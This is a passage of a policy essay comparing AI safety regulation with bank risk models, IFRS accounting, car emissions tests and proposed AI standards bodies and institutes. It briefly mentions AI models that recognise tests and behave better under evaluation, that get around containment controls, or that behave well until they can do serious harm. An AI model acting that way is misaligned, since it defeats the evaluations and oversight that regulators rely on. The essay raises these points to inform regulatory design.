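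The banks may not have done all of this deliberately. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model is too optimistic will tend to offer the best terms and win the business. Its estimates would then be too low even if nobody had adjusted them. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they accept that this competition may explain part of the result, but the higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier. The bias was mostly in new loans. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when the new rules began to apply to them, a change that supervisors would have noticed.

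Supervisors missed it partly because they examined one model at a time and did not see the interest rates. An AI regulator could look for similar evidence in what a developer says when it has no reason to understate its model's abilities. If a developer's safety report rates a model as mediocre at hacking, but its sales team tells security firms that the model can replace their senior staff, an auditor should ask which claim is right.

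More recent evidence is more favorable to banks' models. In *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) examined loans to small and medium-sized companies across the EU between 2017 and 2024. Banks predicted about 1.5 times as many defaults as occurred. Estimates were still too low for about 3% of loans by the test that Casellina and colleagues consider realistic, and for 16.7% by a stricter test that assumes each default is independent of the others. The share of loans with estimates that were too low fell over time.

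The two studies cover different loans and years, so both can be right. Banks are supposed to estimate a long-run average, which should be higher than the default rate in good years. But regulators had also tightened the rules on how banks build their models, and the European Central Bank had reviewed many of the models in person. One would expect the improvement if that work succeeded, but Casellina and colleagues did not test whether it was the cause. Their paper comes from staff of the European Banking Authority, which wrote many of the tighter rules.

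### Giving every bank the same loans

Supervisors can compare banks' own methods without replacing them. In 2013, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* described an exercise in which 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions assessed the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and large companies. Since the loans were identical, any disagreement had to come from the banks' methods or their national supervisors' rules.

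The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. To measure the effect, the Basel Committee assumed that every bank had a 10% ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets and calculated how much the ratio would change if the bank used the group's median risk weights instead of its own. The change was less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks and up to two points for the most extreme banks, so a bank that reported 10% might have had 8% or 12% under the median weights.

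Such an exercise also separates differences in what banks own from differences in how they measure risk. Banks' average risk weights vary widely in public reports, but the Committee found that up to three quarters of the variation came from real differences in what the banks owned, which means that much of it was not manipulation.

The EU now repeats this kind of comparison every year. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) reported in its latest results that banks' estimates of default have gradually moved closer together for several types of loan since 2015, but their estimates of how much they would lose after a default have hardly converged. Supervisors ask why when a bank's results are far from the others', and the EBA notes that supervisors considered most deviations in the market-risk models justified.

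AI developers could do the same exercise and give up very little freedom. A regulator might write a file on an imaginary model, with its scores on several hacking tests, notes from testers, a list of safeguards and a description of the likely attackers. Each company would apply its own framework to the file and report whether the model had crossed a threshold and how the company would respond. If four companies would add safeguards and the fifth would release the model unchanged, the regulator would know to read the fifth company's framework closely.

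The companies could agree and still be wrong. Thirty-two banks could all predict a 1% default rate when the true rate is 3%. A company could also assess the imaginary model carefully, since nothing is at stake, and be more lenient with its own. In the German study, estimates were likewise more accurate where no capital depended on them. A common exercise is therefore a better test of a company's method than of its honesty.

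### A minimum underneath private methods

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee let banks keep using their own models but added an output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standard approach. It must then use the higher of its own total and 72.5% of the standard total.

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* gives an example of a bank whose own models produce a total of 76. The standard approach gives 140, and the bank must use at least 72.5% of that, a floor of 101.5. At the basic requirement of 8%, the capital it must hold rises from about 6.1 to about 8.1. If its own models had produced 110, the bank would have used that figure because it is above the floor.

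The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic estimates. If two banks have standard totals of 140, and one's models produce a figure of 76 and the other's 95, both get the same result, and neither saves anything by reducing its estimates further. The regulator does not have to prove that either model is wrong, which the German supervisors found difficult.

A floor for AI could work in a similar way. Every developer would run a common hacking test alongside its own. If a model reached an agreed score on the common test, its developer would have to add a minimum set of safeguards, whatever the developer's own test showed. The developer would also have to act on any danger that only its own test found. Birch, the hypothetical developer that waited for a score of 70%, could still explain why it prefers that threshold, but it could not release a model that scored 60% without the minimum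 safeguards. The rule would also cover Cedar's model, which did badly on short tasks but could plan long attacks, as long as Cedar's own tests included such attacks.

The banking floor applies to a bank's total, not to each type of loan, and this detail would be dangerous to copy for AI. In the Committee's example, one group of loans has a standard figure of 32, but the bank's own models put it at 5. If those models had given the bank's other assets nearly their full standard weights, its total could have been above the floor of 101.5, and the floor would have had no effect despite the very low estimate for that group. An equivalent rule for AI would let a company offset weak protection against biological weapons with strong protection against cyberattacks, so an AI minimum should apply to each risk separately.

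The floor can also give a bank less reason to prefer safe borrowers. Suppose a bank lends only to very safe companies and its models correctly give them an average weight of 40%. If the standard weight is 100%, the floor raises the average to 72.5%. AI developers would face the same problem if a minimum required expensive safeguards for a model that they had made safe in another way. They would have less reason to look for better methods, because a better method would not reduce what they had to do.

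European regulators are having this argument now. The full floor would raise EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 8% on average by 2033, according to an estimate in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025). A senior official at the French banking supervisor wants to change the floor, arguing that repairs to banks' models have already dealt with the variation (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted the French campaign (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). Banks' risk estimates have improved, which gives the French argument some support. But banks made those improvements under close supervision and while expecting the floor, so they may not last if regulators relax both.

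American regulators proposed a different solution in March 2026. Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* explains that the largest banks would no longer use their own models for credit risk or operational risk (losses from things like fraud and system failures). They could still use models for market risk, with no output floor. Bank regulators can do this because they have a usable standard method to fall back on. No such method exists for most AI risks, so an AI regulator that banned companies' own assessments would have little to put in their place.

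### Common accounts and the people who check them

From 2005, the EU required listed companies to prepare their accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), and many other countries introduced similar requirements. Before that, an investor who wanted to compare a German manufacturer with a French one had to understand two sets of national rules. Supporters expected common standards to make shares easier to trade, or more liquid, because investors who understand a company's accounts are less afraid of buying from someone who knows more than they do.

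Liquidity improved around the time of the change, but several countries had also begun to enforce their accounting rules more actively, for example by reviewing companies' published accounts. The EU introduced new laws on market abuse, company disclosures, takeovers and securities trading within a few years of each other, as Leuz (2015) showed in a presentation. In an early study, *Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World*, Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008) warned against giving the standards all the credit. The gains looked smaller in monthly data, which do more to separate the effect of the standards from that of slower reforms.

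*Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) separated the effects of mandatory IFRS reporting from those of changes in enforcement by comparing countries and companies that had experienced one, both or neither.

| | Enforcement changed substantially | Enforcement did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Company switched to the common standards** | Liquidity improved, in five EU countries | Little evidence of improvement, even in countries with strong legal systems |
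| **Company did not switch at that time** | Liquidity improved by a similar amount | Comparison group |

The most persuasive evidence is in the bottom left of the table, where companies kept their old accounting standards and still gained about as much liquidity as those that switched. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the change in standards itself had little effect on liquidity.

Other accounting researchers, Barth and Israeli (2013), disagree in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*. They think the same evidence, taken at face value, points to a role for both the standards and enforcement. Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024), in *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, describe the original 2013 study as leaving open whether enforcement, the standards or something unobserved produced the gains in those five countries. Five countries are also a small group,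 and governments did not choose at random when to reform. There is still good evidence that common standards did little where nothing else changed, but weaker evidence on whether they added something when enforcement improved too.

Laws like California's SB 53 standardise what AI companies publish but give no state agency the power to test a model. If the accounting result carries over, these laws may make the documents tidier without giving readers much more reason to trust them.

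Liquidity reflects how investors behave, so it measures the accuracy of accounts only indirectly, but it let Christensen and colleagues compare thousands of trades before and after each reform. AI regulators have no similar measure of whether outsiders trust a safety report, and they can't easily compare jurisdictions. Illinois will require audits from 2028 and California does not, but the same few developers sell the same models in both states. If their frameworks improve after 2028, they will improve everywhere at once, and researchers will struggle to tell whether the Illinois audits were the reason.

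### Cars built for a known test

European regulators measured cars' fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions with a test called the New European Driving Cycle. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, following a set pattern of gentle acceleration, steady speeds and stops. Every manufacturer knew the pattern in advance. Regulators needed comparable results, and the test provided them for cars tested in the same way.

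Official carbon dioxide figures for new cars became steadily less accurate. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared them with records from drivers and leasing companies in *From Laboratory to Road* (2016). It found that new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Fontaras, Zacharof and Ciuffo (2017) estimated the 2015 gap at about 40%, or 47.5 grams per kilometre, in a peer-reviewed article, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*.

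A growing gap between official and real fuel use is more misleading than a constant one. Suppose a manufacturer's official fuel use fell 29%, from 7 litres per 100 kilometres in 2001 to 5 litres in 2015. Given the average gaps for those years, real fuel use would have fallen only 7%, from about 7.6 litres to 7.1. If the gap had stayed at its 2001 level of 9%, the official figures would still have been too low, but they would have shown the correct rate of improvement.

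Much of this was legal. The rules gave manufacturers some freedom in how they prepared a car. They could, for example, test it with a fully charged battery in a warm laboratory. Engineers could also design cars to save fuel at the speeds used in the test, which helped less on a motorway. EU limits on average emissions gave companies a strong reason to use every such option. Ordinary driving also differs from any laboratory test, because people use air conditioning and drive up hills, but that had been just as true in 2001.

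In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had illegally installed software in its diesel cars that detected official tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

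Researchers at West Virginia University had found the problem by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), by Thompson, Carder and colleagues, reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. A third car, from a different manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit. Their method worked because every manufacturer had to meet the same limit. If each had chosen its own test and limit, the researchers could have measured the same pollution, but Volkswagen could have said that its cars had passed its own test.

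The EU responded with a more demanding laboratory test and a separate test on real roads, which is harder for a car's software to recognise because the route and conditions vary. It also requires new cars to record their fuel use. In 2024, the European Commission reported from these records that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more on the road than in the new laboratory test, roughly half the earlier gap.

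An AI model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in everyday use, as Volkswagen's software did, even if nobody programmed it to. Besides keeping some questions secret, regulators could follow the EU's example by varying the details of a common test and comparing the results with performance in everyday use. For example, developers could report how often their filters fail both in laboratory tests and in samples of real conversations.

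Road testing a polluting car for a day does almost no harm, but testers can't let an AI model attack a real hospital to find out whether it would succeed. For the most severe dangers, they have to rely on simulations, which the model may recognise as tests.

### Whether common rules make firms fail together

Common rules might also make an industry more fragile. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued this about banking in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). Regulators make mistakes, especially in a field that changes quickly. If every country follows the Basel rules, a mistake in them gives banks everywhere a reason to make the same mistake at once, whereas a mistake in one country's own rules would affect only the banks it regulates. The Basel rules gave low risk weights to home loans and to highly rated securities built from them, and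 many banks held large amounts of both when American house prices fell. Romano proposed keeping the Basel rules but letting countries depart from them if other regulators reviewed the departure and kept watching its effects.

The German evidence weakens the part of this argument that relies on different methods producing independent mistakes. Each of the 45 banks had its own models, but on average they underestimated risk because low estimates saved all of them money. Mistakes are not independent when everyone has the same reason to err in the same direction. AI companies also have a reason to underestimate risk, since a finding of danger delays a release.

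Suppose, though, that the mistakes are honest, and that five developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability. Any one test has a 10% chance of missing it.

| | Five independent tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer misses the danger | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that all five miss it | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |

Which column is better depends on how the harm happens. A banking system can usually survive the failure of one bank but not of most of them, so Romano is right to worry about the bottom row. But a single released model might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, in which case the top row matters more and the shared test is safer.

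Independent tests work better if developers tell one another what they find. If one company discovers that its model can plan a new kind of attack, the other four can look for the same ability, and the danger goes unnoticed only if all five tests miss it. But the others can use the warning only if the company describes its test, model and results in terms they understand. A common report format therefore makes different testing methods more valuable, and a format such as STREAM doesn't require companies to run the same tests.

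There is less variety to protect than the numbers indicate, because real tests are not independent. Developers read the same research, hire the same outside experts and sometimes use the same questions, as three of them did with the Virology Capabilities Test. Romano's worry therefore already applies to some extent, even without a rule that makes companies share tests.

Shared safeguards are riskier than shared tests. If every company used the same filter, an attacker who found a way around it could misuse every model, and nobody could switch to a safer model while the developers fixed the filter. A rule could instead require filters to withstand a certain number of hours of expert attack and let companies design their own. Variety has little value for some protections, such as encryption. Every developer should encrypt its model weights with well-studied methods, because a company that invents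 its own is more likely to make a mistake than to gain from being different.

A regulator could get most of the benefit of both approaches by having every developer run a small common test and at least one serious test of its own design. The common test would let outsiders compare models, and the developers' own tests might find problems it misses.

### What regulators can and cannot count in AI

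As with the pollution planning laws, researchers could judge the rules in these industries because they could measure the results. The German study had nearly 300,000 yearly observations of loans, and thousands of the borrowers defaulted. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes with which to judge common rules for AI developers.

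A regulator could also learn very little from a few years without a catastrophe. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing one in any year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 61%. If each developer's annual risk is 2%, the chance is still about 36%. After five such years, a regulator could not confidently tell whether the risk was 1% or 2%, and the harm would have happened by the time it had enough data to be sure.

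In the common-portfolio exercise, banks' risk estimates differed most for loans to governments, which rarely default, and least for loans to large companies. The Basel Committee thought the shortage of data on rare defaults might be one reason. AI developers have even less data on the events they are estimating, so their estimates will probably differ by more.

The small number of developers also makes the effects of common rules hard to measure. Christensen and colleagues could compare countries, and Behn and colleagues could compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower. With perhaps a dozen AI companies, one unusual firm can change any average, and a regulator can't easily leave half of them under the old rules as a comparison group. The output floor is also based on a long-established standard method, whereas a common AI test would be new, and for its first few years nobody would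 know whether a low score meant that a model was safe.

Some smaller events in AI are common enough to count. Developers could record how often outside experts get past their filters, how often a second team gets the same result from a test, how many serious alerts staff miss, and how often models get around the controls meant to contain them. A regulator could compare these records with each company's predictions, much as bank supervisors compare predicted and actual defaults. If a company predicted that one expert in fifty would get past its filters and ten in fifty did, the regulator would have good evidence that the company was too optimistic, without waiting for a disaster. These records would be less informative about dangers that have no smaller version, such as a model that behaves well until it has the opportunity to do serious harm.

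## Who writes the common practices and how they are revised

Regulators need a common definition of failure to compare how often each company's filters fail. One company might count every harmful answer, while another counts only answers that would help a real attacker. Four kinds of organisation could settle such questions for the whole industry: international standards bodies, government technical institutes, industry bodies and legislatures.

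| | Standards bodies | Government institutes | Industry bodies | Legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who drafts** | Committees of experts, by consensus | Government scientists, often with developers | Developers, or staff they pay for | Elected members, with lobbying from all sides |
| **Who must follow** | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Nobody | Companies that choose to join | Every company the law covers |
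| **How fast the text can change** | Every few years | Months, or longer for joint work between countries | Months | Often years, unless an agency may update the details |
| **Who sees the results** | The company and any certifier it hires | The institute, and the public if it publishes them | Whoever the members agree on | Whoever the law names |
| **What happens on a breach** | The company may lose a certificate | The institute can only complain | The company may lose its membership or reputation | Fines or orders |

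One body can also base its text on another's. An institute might work out how to run a test, a standards body might turn the method into a formal standard, and a legislature might then require it. A company that helps write the first draft could therefore influence a law years later.

### What international standards could add

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford memo, compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The main standards came from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 31000 is for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI.

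The frameworks were better than the general standards on dangers specific to frontier AI. Some let a quick test trigger a longer one, which saves effort when a company has several risks to check. Some also provide for outsiders to stress-test the company's work, or for staff to report serious incidents. The general standards contain little on these measures.

The standards were better than the five frameworks at getting companies to give reasons. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how it will define and measure likelihood and harm when it sets its limits. The frameworks rarely justified their thresholds. Anthropic's was one of the most explicit, explaining that the company had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. That shows where the idea of levels came from, but not why a particular ability belongs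 at a particular level.

Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether the levels within one framework were consistent across domains. A "High" rating for cybersecurity might stand for a much larger or smaller risk than one for biology. A standard could require each company to state the probability and severity each level represents.

ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices, lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could create hazards. AI developers could adopt this rule too. They already rely on comparisons with earlier models, but their frameworks don't make clear whether they examine the differences this carefully. Suppose the developer of the coding model wants to skip some tests because the model scores only slightly higher than its predecessor. If the new model can also work unattended for two days,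 the predecessor's results are a poor guide to what it might do in that time.

The standards also call for organisations to search for risks and record the limits of their knowledge, while the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of risks. According to the memo, OpenAI considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A risk that nobody can measure yet would seem to be excluded, even if it deserves the most attention.

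A company could follow ISO 31000 closely and still manage catastrophic risk badly. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers a late product launch as well as a cyberattack. ISO 14971 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which is closer to what the public cares about. Neither standard specifies which hacking test a developer should run or what score is too high.

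Standards bodies designed their AI risk standards before general-purpose models became common, and Ziosi and colleagues offered their findings as advice for future standards on frontier AI. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act lets providers rely on the Code of Practice until a European harmonised standard is available. A company that follows such a standard will be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Code carries no such presumption, so the people who write the European standard could have more influence than those who wrote the Code.

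*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government AI institutes should help develop standards because they have technical staff, deal with other governments and can bring national experts together. The paper considers three groups of countries that could cooperate: the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, the United States and China with some of those signatories, or a group open to all countries. The first group would probably agree soonest, but a standard written without China would have less influence on the developers of many leading open-weight models, which anyone can download.

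### Government institutes and voluntary access

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But they point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that its access has been under threat.

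In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), the AI Security Institute set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. It is concerned that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially now that dangers can arise while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with developers on better practices, which could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to make them mandatory.

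One reason developers share models with the institute, its director said in March 2025, is that they want to know about any dangers in them (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). This gives a company good reason to cooperate when the institute finds a flaw the company can repair in a day, but less reason if the finding would delay a release by three months while a rival goes ahead.

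The institute's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of a government agency called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the name changed because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks to national security. The tests focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also works with NIST staff to help industry write voluntary standards.

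Some of the centre's other duties could make foreign governments wary of its advice. It represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and works to ensure that the country dominates international standards. Even if a proposal from the centre were technically excellent, a European official would reasonably check whether it also suited American companies.

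A voluntary institute has more freedom with open-weight models because it can test them without the developer's help. CAISSI has completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat such tests. To test a closed model, an institute usually needs the company's permission, and it may also need permission to publish the results.

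Cooperation between institutes takes longer. UK AISI reports that the international network that includes both institutes began in 2024 and completed its first joint guidance in July 2026. At a meeting in Seoul around the same time, members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate AI agents.

### Industry bodies and the White House accord

The Frontier Model Forum has published guidance on evaluations for some time, but its members don't have to follow it. The Forum describes its report on capability assessments as a snapshot of emerging practice across the field, not a description of what any one organisation does. Readers can learn from the report what good practice might look like, but not whether a particular member follows it.

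Companies would take on more under two newer schemes. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

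*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes an accord with four voluntary steps. They include setting up "robust internal controls", working with an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and creating a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

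Board committees and outside auditors are an improvement for companies that had neither. But the auditors assess whether a company's controls work, and controls can work without matching another company's. Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers with different thresholds, could both sign the accord and get good reports. The reports would go to each company's board, so a customer might see neither. The accord leaves open whether lawmakers will make these steps compulsory later. By then, lawmakers would have some experience of which ones worked.

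The other scheme, an AI standards body, could supply the missing criteria. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

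Most of the details are still reported plans. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who spoke to the technology publication The Information. They said the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and expected it to open by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its enforcement powers were still undecided in late September.

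According to Li Jia's 2026 report for the news site Wallstreetcn, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. CAISSI already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had enough resources.

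Developers, auditors and government may all seek the same few experts. The possible scientific advisers in Li's report include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's centre. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. If METR wanted the Authority to certify it as an auditor, Barnes could be advising the body that decides. The Authority would need clear rules on when advisers must recuse themselves.

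FINRA's power comes from the law. Nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it, and it can fine its members or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. The AI companies reportedly wanted federal oversight too. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. That plan stalled. According to Li, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who both later signed the White House accord, publicly opposed it. The White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

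Without government backing, the Authority could have FINRA's structure but little of its power. While a broker that FINRA expels has to stop serving the public, a developer that leaves the Authority could keep selling its models, though some customers or insurers might object. The Authority could still be useful if large customers refused to buy uncertified models, or if a later law required membership.

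### Who could inspect under new laws

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. "Worked around" covers a lot of different conduct, but the general point is hard to dispute, since a company can lawfully lower a standard that it wrote for itself.

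ARI's blueprint for a federal law includes minimum standards, independent checks, and confidential government monitoring of how far companies have automated their own AI research. Under the blueprint, a company that met the federal standard would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state rule, but states could set stricter rules. For example, if the federal law required an audit every two years, a company would still need the yearly audit that Illinois will require.

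OpenAI also has a blueprint, which would strengthen CAISSI (then called CAISI) as the government's leading institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. A developer and a group that criticises it therefore agree that the government should be able to see how quickly AI is speeding up AI research. This is a good candidate for early legislation because a company's customers have no way to observe that speedup.

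The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint lists obligations that have to be met in sequence without stating their prerequisites. For example, the blueprint requires comparable transparency reports, but companies can't write them until someone has agreed on definitions and methods, and a government can't check them until it has hired people who understand them. A law that made every duty start on the same day might produce reports that nobody could use.

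Congress could also establish the government's testing centre by statute. An amendment to H.R. 9363, published by the House Science Committee, would require the Commerce Department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of the law taking effect. An administration can rename or reorganise an office it created, but it needs Congress to abolish one that a statute requires.

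A law can give duties to companies other than the developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which never became law, also covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. Those suppliers could help an inspector because they may know about a large training run that the developer has not reported.

In Britain, a committee of MPs has argued for going beyond voluntary access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements, several of which concern inspection. The government has no legal power to obtain a model for testing, nobody independently verifies companies' claims, companies do not have to report incidents, and no authority can restrict or halt a release.

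Suppose the AI Security Institute found that the coding model could break into well-defended networks, while the company's own tests suggested it could not. The institute could warn the company but not delay the release. Like Caputo and colleagues, the committee wants the government to make the final decisions about what risk society should accept, and Parliament to hold the government to account for them.

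The government does not have to adopt the recommendations of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and a British law would have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could make inspection a condition of selling a model in the country, but a company might choose not to sell there. Britain also could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one.

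### Whether large developers would write rules to suit themselves

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding what they are and who gets to take part. Members of Britain's House of Lords similarly warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024).

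The founders of a standards body could make its rules too weak, or make them hard for others to meet. If their own models scored 60%, 62% and 65% on a hacking test, they would have a reason to set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 70%. They could also require server-side filters, which they already have but which open-weight developers cannot make users keep.

The plans for the Standards Authority give this worry some support. Li reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though the Authority's standards could apply to them once their models were capable enough. By then, the founders might have settled most of the rules.

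Gomez has his own interests, since Cohere competes with these companies and its framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded. His criticism could still be right, and it applies to any industry body that lets its largest members write the rules.

The best reason to involve large developers anyway is that they know how their models behaved during training, which tests were useless and how attackers get past filters. A standard written without them could easily require the wrong tests. But outsiders can ask for this knowledge without giving the companies control of the text. McCaslin and colleagues consulted experts from several sectors, including AI companies, for the reporting standard STREAM. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the EU's Code.

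An industry body could also make bias easier to spot. With each threshold it proposed, it could publish a table showing how existing models would have fared under several alternatives. If a 60% threshold would have required new safeguards for all three founders' models and a 70% threshold for none of them, the founders would have to explain publicly why they preferred 70%. This would not prevent capture, but it would give smaller developers and regulators a specific decision to challenge.

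### Fixed costs and open-weight developers

Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends them to. A $1 million audit is a minor expense for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but a tenth of revenue for one with $10 million. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that overly strict security rules could create barriers for small firms. It also notes in the same report that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation is adequate, so it does not treat the cost as a reason to have no rules.

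Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does for most of its requirements. But a revenue limit would also exempt a new company that has no products but has raised $3 billion from investors. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests applying the rules to developers that spend above a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. This would cover the new company and exempt a university lab that adapts someone else's model. ARI also limits its blueprint to a handful of well-resourced developers.

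Spending thresholds would not cover a company that found a very cheap way to build a dangerous model. A law could let the regulator cover individual developers after testing their models, which would be easiest for models with public weights.

Common standards can also lower a small developer's costs. Suppose a good test for biological risks costs $2 million to design and $50,000 to run. If each of ten developers designs and runs its own test, they spend $20.5 million in total. If they share one design, they spend $2.5 million, or $250,000 each. A government institute could design the test at public expense, so that each developer would pay only the $50,000 to run it. The British institute already gives away some of its tools, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AI safety non-profits around the world use them.

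A shared test doesn't solve the problem for open-weight developers, who can't carry out some of the usual safeguards however much they spend. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't ban a user, fix a filter or withdraw the model. A rule requiring those measures would effectively ban releasing weights, even for harmless models.

A fairer rule would be based on what a model can do after testers have tried to remove its safeguards, as an attacker would. If it still could not help with serious attacks, perhaps because the developer had left dangerous material out of its training, the developer could release it. If the model became dangerous without its safeguards, the developer should not release its weights, however small the company was. Some open-weight developers would lose business. But a cyberattack does the same harm whether or not the attackers' model was free, and the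 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is right to treat irreversible releases as a separate problem.

### Keeping slow standards current

ISO reviews its standards every five years. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes some standards jointly with ISO, can go three to twelve years between reviews. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework in about three years, and the coding test SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful in less than two. A formal standard that named such a test could outlast the test's usefulness by years. According to Hersey, the director of the British institute also warned in 2025 against expecting mature standards for today's AI while developers are looking ahead to far more disruptive technology.

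But much of what Ziosi and colleagues want in a standard would not go out of date so fast. Whatever the next model can do, companies will need to say who is responsible for a risk, explain their thresholds and record their doubts. A standards body could put these duties in a formal text and leave the choice of tests to guidance that a technical institute updates several times a year. ISO can also publish specifications that require less agreement than a full standard.

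Slow revision also has an advantage, because a standard that needs the agreement of experts from many countries is much harder to change for one company's convenience. A company that can revise its own rules in a week can weaken them that quickly too, perhaps just before a release. Zhu found that companies often failed to explain such changes clearly.

The hardest part is writing a law that refers to a standard that changes quickly. If California required developers to meet the 2027 edition of an industry body's hacking standard, companies would still have to follow that edition in 2029, even if it had become useless. If the law instead required "the latest edition", a few companies could change their own legal duties by voting to amend the standard, with no public official involved.

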